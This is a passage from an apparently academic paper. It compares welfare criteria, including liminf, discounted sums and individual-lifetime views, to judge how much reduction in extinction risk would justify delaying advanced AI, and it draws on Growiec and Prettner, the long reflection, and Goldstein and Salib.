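Delaying the most advanced AI systems is a good test of the criteria because it sacrifices some welfare for a limited time but may permanently change what follows. Suppose welfare is 0.6 today. Deploying the systems now has a 90% chance of raising it to 0.95 forever and a 10% chance of causing extinction. Waiting a year keeps welfare at 0.6 for that year and gives researchers time to reduce the risk.

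Under a pure tail criterion, the lost year has no weight, so any reduction in the risk justifies losing it. Under the discounted sum with β = 0.97, the risk must fall from 10% to about 9.2% or less to justify the loss. The table compares several ways of counting the lost year.

| Way of valuing the future | Smallest cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Liminf | any |
| Discounting only for a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 0.03 percentage points |
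| Mixture, θ = 0.5 | 0.41 |
| One person's remaining life, with a 2% yearly risk of death | 0.55 |
| Discounted sum, β = 0.97 | 0.83 |
| One person's remaining life, if AI cuts the risk of death to 0.1% | 1.8 |

The last row shows the strongest case against delay based on the interests of people now alive. Growiec and Prettner mention that AI could cure diseases and so reduce mortality. If it did, the 2% of people who died during the year of delay would miss nearly all the benefits. To justify the delay, the risk of extinction would then have to fall by about as much as the share of people who die while waiting.

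The same reasoning leads to conclusions that few would accept for society as a whole. A person with yearly welfare of 0.6 and a yearly death risk of 2% can expect 30 more units of welfare, compared with 950 at a welfare of 0.95 and a death risk of 0.1%. Someone who cared only about their own life would accept an extinction risk of up to 97% for that improvement. They would accept up to 68% even if AI raised welfare to 0.95 but only halved the death risk, to 1%. These figures leave out everyone not yet born. If later generations count equally and the population is constant, individual deaths no longer affect the discount rate, as in *The Paradox of Doom*, and the required cut in risk falls to that of the second row. A planner can give the living some priority without ignoring future generations, but the case for haste then depends on how much priority the living get.

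The values in Growiec and Prettner's model justify longer delays. With γ = 1, a discount rate of 3% and a boom of 30% a year, a planner would delay the boom for about eight years to remove a 10% risk of extinction. With γ = 1.5, the planner would rather forgo transformative AI altogether than accept a 10% risk, and so would accept any delay that removed it.

Ord and MacAskill have suggested a much longer pause, the "long reflection", in which a safe society would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill thinks it might be worth taking many centuries over this. In the example above, a 200-year pause at 0.6 that removed all risk would be worth about 0.60 to the discounting planner, compared with 0.86 for deploying the systems at once. That planner would accept the pause only if the initial risk were above 37%, and at that level never deploying the systems would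 be almost as good. The liminf ranks the pause higher than immediate deployment at any initial risk.

A delay might also make the tail itself worse. Goldstein and Salib point out that each year of delay puts more of the cosmos beyond reach. Losing those galaxies would mainly reduce how many people could live, not how well each could live, so it hardly affects the five streams, but it matters to a planner who adds up welfare across a population.

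They also raise a political risk that the streams do capture. At a growth rate of 3%, output would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years, so a society that wanted to reflect before such a change would first have to prevent it. That might require bans on AI development and space settlement, and the institutions that enforced the bans might not give up their power afterwards. Suppose a delay cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% but may also leave behind the mediocre regime, with welfare of 0.4 for ever. The expected tail value falls if the chance of that regime is above about 2%. Above that level, a planner who cares only about the tail would have to reject a long pause, and would have good reason to prefer a short one with a fixed end.
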